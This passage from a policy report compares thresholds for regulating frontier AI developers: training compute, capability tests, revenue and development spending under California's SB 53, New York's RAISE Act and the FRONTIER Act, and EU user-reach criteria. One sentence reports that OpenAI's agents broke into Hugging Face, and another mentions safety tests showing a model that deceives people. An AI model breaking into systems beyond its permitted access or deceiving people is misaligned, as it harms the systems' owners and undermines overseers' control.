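The example ends up less than 6% over the American threshold, so a small amount of work can determine whether a model crosses it. The formula can also be off by a few percent. The Commission's guidelines allow two ways to estimate compute, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware that ran the training. A developer this close to a threshold could get different answers from the two methods, so it would be wise to assume that the law covers it.

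Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 3.2 × 10^25, which would be a very large project. Even then, the ordinary documentation duties cover only the changes and the new training data.

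### How many models and developers are above each line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations. The developers included the Chinese companies ByteDance and Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below 10^25 but could not rule them out. Only two models, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above the American threshold of 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, was speculative, and its likely range extended down to half the American threshold.

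Those counts are now well over a year old. Sexton wrote in May 2026 that only a handful of models were believed to have passed 10^26, but he relied on Epoch AI's work from 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 in its central scenario, 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario. Its central projection for 2030 is 235. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

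The central projection assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, compute would grow tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in only about 18 months.

Projections of the number of large models overstate how quickly the laws will reach new companies, because a few developers train many of those models. California's heaviest duties apply to developers, so a third or fourth frontier model from OpenAI does not bring another company under the law. There seems to be no comparable forecast of the number of developers. The number that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is probably still small, given what a run of that size costs.

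Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI regarded only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Where it lacked details of the training, it often inferred compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, for instance. If that estimate were too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10^26, well over the American threshold.

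Regulators depend on developers for this information too. PPC Land reports that an EU notification must include the provider's own compute estimate and the method used to produce it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical way to check such figures or to confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run.

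Cloud companies' billing records already allow some checks, because they show which chips a customer used and for how long, but they do not cover developers that train in their own data centres. Chips could also meter their own operations in a way that is hard to tamper with. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A stock market listing would not provide the missing information, because company accounts report computing spending in dollars and do not give the number of operations used to train each model. The California Department of Technology must review the state's definitions and consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify them.

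### Capability that training compute does not measure

The main objection to training-compute thresholds is that a model's abilities depend less and less on the size of its pre-training run. Since late 2024, leading developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such a model can do better with more computing power at the time of use, without further training. Developers also connect models to software tools and let them work through long tasks, which gives a model abilities it would not have alone.

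In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari notes that neither the EU's compute threshold nor the one in the revoked executive order counts the compute used to run a model. In early 2025, Caputo had doubted that the EU's phrase "cumulative" training compute could be read to include it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can fail, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models have both become more important.

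A related problem is that a company can start from a model someone else has released, or train its own on a stronger model's answers. Some of the new model's ability then comes from compute used in another training run, so counting only the new model's own training compute understates what went into it.

How much this weakens existing laws depends on where the extra ability comes from. Reinforcement learning is a form of training, so California already counts it. Computing power used to run the model is harder to account for, because the developer may not know in advance how much of it customers will pay for.

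The thresholds have still identified the leading companies tolerably well. Sexton listed seven frontier models in May 2026, each from a different developer. A threshold of 10^25 applied to Epoch AI's list from a year earlier would have captured all of those developers except DeepSeek. It would also have captured six developers that Sexton left out, including Aramco and Inflection, a small American company. This is a rough check, since Sexton's choice of models involved judgement and DeepSeek may have crossed the threshold since. But it fits the view, which Ansari shares with Bommasani and colleagues, that training compute is useful for a first screening.

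### Better accounting

One reply to the objection is to keep using compute but count it more completely. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose that a developer count all the compute it uses on a project, including compute for generating training data, training any other model whose outputs it uses, and running versions it later discards. They would exclude resources that anyone can download for free, partly because the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace. Developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to explain them in an itemised report that an auditor could check.

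Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped train V3. Epoch AI treats the two as a single model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. Both descriptions can be true if the company made R1 from an early version of V3 and then used it to improve the final one. Any rule that assigns compute to individual models has to account for models that are used to develop each other.

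In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended a narrower count that would leave out discarded versions and calculations that the hardware repeats. Casper and colleagues think this would let developers omit large parts of their work. But the narrower count is a better measure of capability, because failed experiments add little to what the finished model can do. Including them makes the total harder to manipulate, so lawmakers have to decide whether that matters more than measuring capability well.

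Casper and colleagues would leave out of the compute total any training whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it. If all the later training in the example above were of this kind, the model would stay at 9.6 × 10^25, below the American threshold. California's definition counts fine-tuning whatever its purpose, so it would cover the same model. To apply Casper and colleagues' rule, a regulator would have to decide whether each piece of training made the model safer without making it more capable.

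Better accounting of training compute solves most of the problem of reused models and captures all training after the first run. It cannot capture inference compute, because even a complete record of how a developer built a model does not show how much compute the model will later use on a customer's problem.

### Capability tests

The other reply is to measure what the model can do. Developers already try to do this in their safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability levels at which they promise stronger security and tighter control over release. A company can work with loosely worded levels because it interprets them itself, but a law has to be clear enough that a developer can tell whether it is covered and a court would reach the same conclusion.

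California came close to writing a capability threshold into law. The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a 2024 model above that line on common benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models). This test was meant to keep the law effective as better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. But the first model on Epoch AI's list to pass 10^26 appeared in February 2025, so there was no known 2024 model to compare with. The Assembly later replaced the test with the $100 million cost condition, which narrowed the bill's coverage instead of widening it.

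A workable capability threshold needs a test as well as a description of the ability. Suppose a legislature wants to cover models that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so experts must choose safer tasks that stand in for it and decide what score is too high. They must also decide how long the model may work on each task, which tools it can use, and whether its safeguards are switched on. Executive Order 14110 covered models even if their safeguards prevented users from reaching the dangerous ability. Somebody also has to run the test, and the law has to specify what happens if the result is unclear.

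Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is expensive. It requires specialists who understand the danger and people who know how to get the best performance from a model, and some of the material has to stay secret. The testers may have to repeat the work whenever the developer changes the model significantly. By comparison, one person with the developer's records can estimate training compute in a few minutes.

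Test results are also easier to dispute than an agreed count of operations. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, and a developer that wants to avoid extra duties has a reason to prefer the first explanation. Reasoning models' scores also depend heavily on how much computing they use during the test. Epoch AI would not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its test scores, because the extra computing at the time of use had changed the relationship between training compute and scores. A law would have to specify how much computing the test allows, and a customer might later pay for more than that.

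Tests go out of date as well. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, once separated strong models from weak ones, but the best models now score so high that it barely distinguishes between them. Questions can also leak into training data, and a good score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. A statute that named one benchmark and one passing score could become useless within a few years, while a phrase such as "high capability" would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them.

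A model's final abilities cannot be tested until training ends, so a capability threshold is much easier to apply to release than to training. It does little to help a regulator address dangers that arise before training ends.

*Legal Considerations* also discusses covering models that regulators do not yet understand. US chemicals law similarly treats any substance missing from an official list as new. A model would leave the category once officials knew enough about its abilities and risks, so the definition would change as the field advanced. Officials would still need a way to recognise an unfamiliar model before examining it, and would probably have to rely on a measure such as training compute.

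## Thresholds based on the developer: revenue and development spending

A legislature that doubts it can measure AI models well can instead base its thresholds on the companies that build them. California and New York do this in part by applying their heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would also count what a company spends on developing AI.

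Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would go further and make company size the main test. Dean Ball is a policy writer who had joined the White House science office by the time the paper came out, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They use "entity-based regulation" to mean rules that apply to a company because of facts about it, such as its yearly spending, and that deal with its risky activities as a whole.

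### The argument for regulating companies

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rules for frontier AI must apply before anyone knows which models are dangerous, because much of their value lies in finding out.
2. No measurable property of a model identifies the dangerous ones well enough to decide who has duties.
3. Much of the danger comes from how a company operates, so examining its models one at a time will miss it.
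4. Rules on how customers use AI cannot deal with dangers that arise in training, and they burden far more people.
5. Few companies work at the frontier, and those companies change more slowly than their models do.
6. The law should therefore cover a company because of its size, using a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development.

The claim about timing is a stronger argument against capability thresholds than against other kinds. If a company takes on new duties as soon as its tests show that a model deceives people, it has a reason to run fewer tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be especially harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these models. A training compute threshold doesn't create that incentive, because safety test results don't change how much compute a developer has used.

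Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument against compute thresholds is that the abilities of reasoning models depend partly on computing power at the time of use. They also raise cases that no compute law has settled. A model that keeps learning after release has no clear end to its training. A developer might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a powerful successor that stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that as training runs grow, the strongest models will probably exceed any fixed threshold. But they expect the threshold then to cover too many companies for regulators with few technical staff to oversee. This part of their case is mostly a prediction, since compute has so far identified the leading companies reasonably well.

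Ball and Ramakrishnan's best examples concern the company as a whole. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method from a badly guarded developer, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A developer might also have a very capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a much weaker model that does. Either might be fairly safe alone, and testing one would not show what the two could do together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, where a failure of internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, medicines, which US law regulates product by product, rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory because of something their maker does.

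These examples show that duties should extend to the whole company, but not that the company's size should decide who has them. A law can use one model to identify a developer and then regulate everything the developer does, and California largely does so. A single frontier model brings its developer under the law, and a large frontier developer must then explain its security and internal governance as well as its model testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this kind of hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step. Their case for a spending test therefore depends mostly on whether a spending threshold is easier to define and keep up to date than a compute threshold.

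Ball and Ramakrishnan use a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, to show the burden of regulating uses of AI. The bill would have required businesses to assess the risks of AI systems that affected decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. They argue that its wording was so broad that a small business might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media. But they also say that the bill exempted small businesses as users, so the example works only for a larger employer. HB 1709 also dealt with discrimination, and it is weak evidence of how burdensome a narrow rule would be, such as one on the use of AI in biological research. Their argument that customers have little ability to detect deception that a model learned in training is more convincing.

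Ball and Ramakrishnan counted between five and ten American companies at the frontier in 2025, and most of the names have stayed the same since. But their finances can change quickly, as Anthropic's fourteenfold growth in a year shows, so the claim about stability is only partly right. Such growth does not change whether a minimum size test covers the leaders, because they are already above the threshold. A newcomer, however, can go from well below the threshold to well above it between one annual measurement and the next.

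### A spending test and how a company might escape it

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must aim at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level. A company that worked only on self-driving cars would presumably not be covered. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they suggest a legislature could instead count only spending on computing power, or combine several measures.

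Because the threshold counts planned as well as past spending, it covers fast-growing companies earlier. A developer that budgets $2 billion in January has duties from that month, even if it spent very little the year before. It could try to delay them by budgeting $950 million and overspending, but it would then meet the past-spending test the following January, so the delay would last less than a year.

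A company might also divide its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that US law can already deal with this. Courts sometimes look behind a company to its owners, labour law can treat closely connected businesses as one employer, and banking law asks whether companies are under common control. They add that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few companies. That argument is more convincing for a famous laboratory than for a private company that regulators have not yet heard of.

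Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that a size test will miss dangerous small developers. If the ability to help make biological weapons spreads to cheap models, rules for the biggest spenders won't be enough. They reply that the leading companies would still pose distinct risks and need their own rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. They consider restricting possession of powerful models but fear this would threaten personal liberty, and they favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

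That reply justifies special rules for the leading developers, but not an exemption for everyone else. A legislature that adopts a size test has to decide separately what duties to give smaller developers. California eventually gave them a short list.

### How California arrived at $500 million

In early July 2025, California's SB 53 covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, explains why the bill's author agreed to add a revenue test of $100 million a year. The committee wanted to spare smaller start-ups, and it cited Bommasani and colleagues' advice that compute works best as a first filter. It took the $100 million figure from a proposal for transparency rules that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.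 With the revenue test, the bill no longer depended on the price of computing to protect start-ups, and the same amendments removed a legislative finding that the compute threshold captured only "highly resourced developers".

By September the figure had risen to $500 million. The committee wrote a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, and listed the increase among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. It did not derive the new figure from any estimate of risk or compliance costs. The figure was a political compromise, as statutory thresholds often are, so later legislators will get little help from it in deciding whether $500 million is still right.

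Raising the revenue threshold exempted more companies from the bill's heaviest duties, but California also extended some duties to frontier developers below the threshold. Under the July version, those developers were not "large developers" and had no transparency or incident-reporting duties. The September version created two tiers, so they still have to publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents.

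Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to the revenue test even after the increase. They wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk, and quoted Bommasani and colleagues' criticism of company-size rules. Large developers belong to some of these groups and would gain if smaller rivals had the same duties, but the objection is fair. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. He nevertheless signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Anthropic supported the exemptions, arguing that smaller companies were less likely to build powerful models.

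### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the two states' size tests as identical. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities' academic research.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. The governor's amendments that December replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The change made the rules simpler for companies operating in both states, but it removed laboratories with high spending and little revenue from the top tier.

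Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act lists it, along with the California and New York laws, as a target of the bill's preemption clause, which would stop states from imposing certain kinds of new duties on AI developers. If that clause takes effect as its sponsors intend, the most important size tests will be federal.

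### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its cosponsors. Another cosponsor, Scott Franklin of Florida, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had a single size test, which defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Section-by-Section Summary*).

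The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces that test with two tiers, and a developer must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to fall into either. A large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check that it follows the framework. A very large one also needs a government-licensed assessor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

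| Category | Revenue | AI development spending | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer, California and New York | Above $500 million | No test | One year |
| Large frontier developer, FRONTIER Act | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | 36 months |
| Very large frontier developer, FRONTIER Act | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | 36 months |

These figures are easy to misread because they cover different periods. The FRONTIER Act adds up three years of revenue and spending, so its lower revenue threshold averages only about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's threshold. Its lower spending threshold averages $333 million a year, a third of the amount in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample. Any company with a modestly successful product will exceed the revenue threshold, so spending will usually determine whether it counts as large.

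The period also moves, because a developer has to calculate its totals for the preceding 36 months on the first day of every month. It can therefore enter a tier at any time of year and stay there for some time after its business shrinks. A company that spent $12 billion in one year and then stopped developing AI would still meet the upper spending test until enough of that year had dropped out of the period. This seems reasonable, since the company would probably still hold the models it had built.

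These figures are from the bill as introduced, and Congress could still change them. In mid-September, the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models, which would affect the bill's content more than its reach (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

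### What counts as development spending

The bill counts money that a company pays or owes for the development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation of AI. It counts this money whether the company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years.

Suppose a developer pays $3 billion for chips that it uses only for training. If it spreads the cost evenly over five years in its accounts, it records an expense of $600 million a year, or $1.8 billion over the bill's 36-month period. The bill counts the full $3 billion. Otherwise, a developer could equip itself for very large training runs well before its recorded expenses reflected the spending.

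Most developers use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' requests, but the bill's list does not include running a finished model for customers. The company therefore has to divide the cost, and the definition gives no method for doing so. If it attributes 40% of the $3 billion to development, $1.2 billion counts and it meets the lower spending threshold, but at 30% only $900 million counts and it falls short. A company might base the split on hours of chip time, electricity or something else, and a private company would publish no accounts for outsiders to compare it with.

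The definition is broader than Ball and Ramakrishnan's in that it isn't limited to general-purpose models. If a car maker has trained a frontier model, its spending on self-driving software counts as well. That could put a company with a small general-purpose AI project in the same tier as a specialist laboratory. The compute threshold limits this problem, because the bill doesn't cover a car maker that has never trained a frontier model.

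Spending on security and evaluation counts too, so a developer that tests its models more thoroughly moves slightly closer to the next tier. Casper and colleagues would exclude training done only for safety from compute totals to avoid a similar disincentive. The disincentive probably matters less here, since few companies would cut back on security to stay below $1 billion.

Revenue is simpler to define and check than development spending. Accountants have detailed rules for it, and auditors apply them every year. A regulator with access to a private developer's books could confirm revenue fairly quickly but might have to argue with the company about which costs belong to AI development. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to measure development spending. Their view that legislators can follow companies more easily than models is plausible, but it is truer of revenue.

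### Affiliates

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all add the figures of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The rule prevents a group from splitting its business to keep each part below the threshold. It also means that a small laboratory counts as large if it belongs to a large group. Since SpaceX took over xAI, for example, revenue from rockets and satellite internet counts towards xAI's size. DeepSeek's founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue should count towards DeepSeek's.

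Investors that do not control a developer are not its affiliates. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, but their revenue doesn't count as Anthropic's unless one of them has control. Two laboratories with the same models and budget can therefore have different duties, because a laboratory owned by a profitable company exceeds a revenue threshold immediately, while one funded by many minority investors may not reach it for years. The independent laboratory is also more likely to be private and to publish no accounts.

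The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or whose connection with the other runs through that intermediary. Read literally, this excludes a parent company that owns a developer directly, which is the most common corporate structure. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control. The federal wording is probably a drafting mistake, and a regulator would no doubt resist the literal reading, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would fix it. The bill's definitions also don't explain what control means, which could cause disputes about an investor with, say, 40% of the votes.

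### Four invented companies

Suppose that four companies with no affiliates have each trained a frontier model. Companies A, B and C began work at the start of last year, so last year's figures are also their totals for the FRONTIER Act's 36-month period. Company D's figures cover its first two years. Assume that it spent $2 billion on development in the first year and $9 billion in the second, and that revenue and spending were spread evenly over each year.

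| Company | California (SB 53) | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no revenue, $3 billion spent | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large | Covered |
| B: $80 million revenue, $1.2 billion spent | Frontier developer, not large | Large | Covered |
| C: $700 million revenue, $900 million spent | Large | Frontier developer, not large | Not covered |
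| D: $450 million revenue in year 1, $4 billion in year 2 | Not large until the start of year 3 | Large during year 1; very large early in year 3 | Covered in both years |

Company A is the hardest case for a revenue test. Its $3 billion would pay for more than 20 training runs at the American compute threshold, at 2024 prices of about $140 million each. California still leaves it in the lower tier because it sells nothing. The FRONTIER Act also measures spending, but the result is the same because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests. If A had just over $50 million in sales within the 36 months, it would become a large frontier developer even if its models stayed the same.

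Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but calls this a loophole. He gives the example of a research company that spends well over $10 billion before it earns anything. He would classify a developer as very large if it met either the revenue or the spending test. With the same change to the lower tier, Company A would count as large.

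Because the bill counts revenue from any business, King's either/or rule could put companies that do little AI work in the top tier. A supermarket chain with $5 billion in sales over three years would enter that tier as soon as it trained a frontier model, even if that model was its only AI project. A test based only on spending would cover A but not the supermarket chain.

The revenue test seems to add little once the law measures spending. A developer without revenue probably has few customers, which limits the harm that outsiders can do with its models. But someone could still steal a model that has never been on sale, and a company can lose control of one that only its own staff use. If a developer has found $10 billion for development, its lack of revenue also does not show that it cannot afford an outside assessment.

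A spending test can cover a developer that has some revenue but not enough to meet a revenue test. Company B has too little revenue to count as large in California, and would have had too little even under the $100 million test of July 2025. It counts as large under the FRONTIER Act because it spends $1.2 billion.

Company C, by contrast, earns enough to be large in California but spends $100 million too little to be large under the federal bill. It would also have been large under Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. If the FRONTIER Act displaced California's duties, C would no longer have to publish a safety framework, even though neither the company nor its models had changed. Whether that is a loss depends on whether revenue or spending better indicates the danger. Spending seems the better indicator, because it pays for larger training runs and more research, while C's revenue may come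 from a business that has little to do with AI.

An annual test lags behind Company D's growth. California bases its test on revenue from the preceding calendar year, so throughout year 2 it uses D's $450 million from year 1. D's year 2 revenue passes $500 million in mid-February, but D does not count as large until the following January. During those ten and a half months, it could release several models without the duties that apply to an established competitor.

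The FRONTIER Act shortens the delay by updating its totals every month. D qualifies as large before the end of year 1. By the end of year 2 it has spent $11 billion, enough for the upper tier, but its revenue over the two years is $4.45 billion, below the required $5 billion. If sales continue at the same rate, its revenue total passes $5 billion during February of year 3, and D becomes very large on 1 March. Without the revenue test, it would have entered the upper tier late in year 2, when its spending reached $10 billion.

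### The leaders and the $500 million line

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. At that rate, it reaches California's $500 million revenue threshold in less than three days. OpenAI's forecast of $35 billion in revenue for 2026 is 70 times the threshold. Alphabet and Meta passed it through advertising long before either had trained a frontier model.

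When California adopted its $500 million revenue threshold, the leading developers already earned far more. Anthropic earned more than twice that amount in the first half of 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill. Raising the figure from $100 million therefore affected only companies with revenue between the two amounts, and the best-known developers would have the heaviest duties in 2026 either way.

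California's revenue test would still cover Anthropic and OpenAI on their 2026 revenue if the threshold were $5 billion a year instead of $500 million. The exact amount matters more for newer laboratories. A laboratory with a popular product may now pass $500 million within months, so the test mainly delays its heaviest duties until the next calendar year. A laboratory that chooses to do research and sell nothing remains exempt from those duties indefinitely, however much it spends.

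## Thresholds based on reach: users, dependence and systemic importance

Some European laws and American proposals use reach to try to measure how far the rest of society relies on a developer's models, which revenue and spending do not show. Reach can mean the number of people who use a developer's products, how far businesses and public services depend on them, or how much harm would spread if the developer failed. A developer can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A free chatbot might have 50 million users who would barely notice its disappearance, while a model that schedules operations in 40 hospitals would have few users but matter a great deal. A developer with no important customers might still owe so much money that its bankruptcy would badly hurt its lenders and suppliers.

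California's and New York's frontier AI laws set no thresholds based on user numbers, which fits their focus on catastrophes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, points out that EU law also covers societal harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

### The EU AI Act's user criteria

Annex XIII of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists seven criteria that the European Commission must consider before placing a model below the compute threshold in the strictest tier. Five cover characteristics of the model itself, such as its training data and test results. The other two are whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market and how many registered end users it has.

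The Commission must presume a high impact once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The Annex gives no figure for end users. Reaching 10,000 business users meets only one criterion, and the Commission must still decide whether the model belongs in the strictest tier. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new, detailed reasons.

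The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is fewer than one in 3,000. The words "made available" make the threshold even easier to meet. A model in a large cloud company's catalogue might qualify because 10,000 registered customers could use it, even if hardly any did. Counting active business users would avoid this problem.

It is also unclear whether reach alone can justify designation. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, considers it legally feasible to take reach into account. It cites a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market due to its reach. But the Act's definition limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose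 models. A recital cannot override that definition, so the provider of a widely used model without such capabilities would have a reasonable argument against designation in court.

### What counts as a user

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing questions into a chatbot. They leave out people who only read an article a model wrote or see posts it selected, because otherwise almost everyone on the internet would count. They prefer to count the users who send a model more than a set number of requests in a set period, probably a month.

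Many people use a model through another company's product. If a developer sells access to a travel company whose booking app has 2 million users, the developer sees only one customer. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require every sufficiently large company that offers a model to report its users, and a regulator would add up the reports. The total in this example would be 2,000,001, because the travel company counts as one user of the developer. Someone who used the same model through two apps would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect such errors to be negligible.

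Replacing a model can also distort the user count. The AI Act regulates models, but a developer may change the model behind a product without most users noticing. If a chatbot divides 60 million users equally among four models, each model has 15 million, so a threshold of 45 million would cover the chatbot but none of its models. This could happen without any attempt at evasion, because developers release new versions for ordinary commercial reasons.

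Outsiders cannot easily estimate user numbers that companies don't publish. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys because people rarely know which model they are using, and downloads and web searches because these measure popularity rather than use. A user threshold therefore depends on company reports, as a revenue threshold does for a private developer. But a law can require a company to publish its user numbers without requiring full financial accounts, and the EU already does this for online platforms and search engines.

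### ChatGPT and the 45 million line

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies its strictest tier of rules to online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services must publish their user figures every six months, regardless of ownership. OpenAI therefore reports how many people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, although it publishes no financial accounts.

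The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* give the earlier user figures. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* gives the figure at the time of designation, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest.

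| Reporting date | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Published 22 October 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Latest figure at designation, August 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot in the Act's strictest tier (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The designation came more than ten months after OpenAI published a user figure well over twice the threshold. The tier covers only platforms and search engines, and ChatGPT did not clearly fit either description, though its user figure was never in doubt. The Commission decided that ChatGPT was a "hybrid service" and that its ability to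 search the web made it a search engine.

That classification leaves the status of part of ChatGPT uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that only some of ChatGPT's EU users use search, since a conversation need not involve the web. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a system related to search.

The extra duties apply from January 2027. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* lists the risks that OpenAI must assess, including illegal content, harm to minors, damage to users' mental well-being and effects on elections. Most of these harms grow as more people use a service. The list also includes public security, but the Digital Services Act regulates the service people use and does not specifically cover a more capable model that OpenAI has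 kept for its own staff.

### A user threshold in a US draft

Dean Ball, who with Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers by their spending, has also drafted a federal statute with a threshold based on user numbers. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require a developer with at least 25 million monthly active US users to publish a model specification, a document that sets out how its AI should behave. The duty would apply if minors might foreseeably use the product. A developer of a language model made mainly for children would have the same duty regardless of how many users it had.

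A monthly active user is a person in the United States who starts at least one logged-in session, or makes at least one request through the developer's programming interface, in a calendar month. People who use a chatbot without logging in don't count. The draft combines the figures for similar products and for affiliates. Under the draft, owning 25% of the votes is enough to control an affiliate, whereas the FRONTIER Act doesn't define control.

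The draft averages users over twelve months, which delays the duty for fast-growing products. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in its first month and gains another 10 million every month. If the months before launch count as zero, the twelve-month average is 23.3 million after month 7 and 30 million after month 8, when the chatbot already has 80 million users. The developer then has 120 days to publish, by which time the chatbot has about 120 million users. A shorter averaging period would reduce the delay but would catch more products that are only briefly popular.

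Ball requires a developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risk if it and its affiliates spend at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over 36 months, regardless of how many users it has. The number of users is a sensible threshold for child safety duties, since a harmful chatbot affects more children when more children use it. It is less suitable for catastrophic risk because a developer can build a dangerous model before it has any customers.

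### Dependence and the gatekeeper test

The EU's best-developed test of dependence comes from competition law. The *Digital Markets Act* (2022) regulates gatekeepers, companies that stand between businesses and their customers. A company is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, provides a listed service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users, and has an entrenched position or can be expected to have one soon. The list includes search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants.

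Each condition has a numerical presumption:

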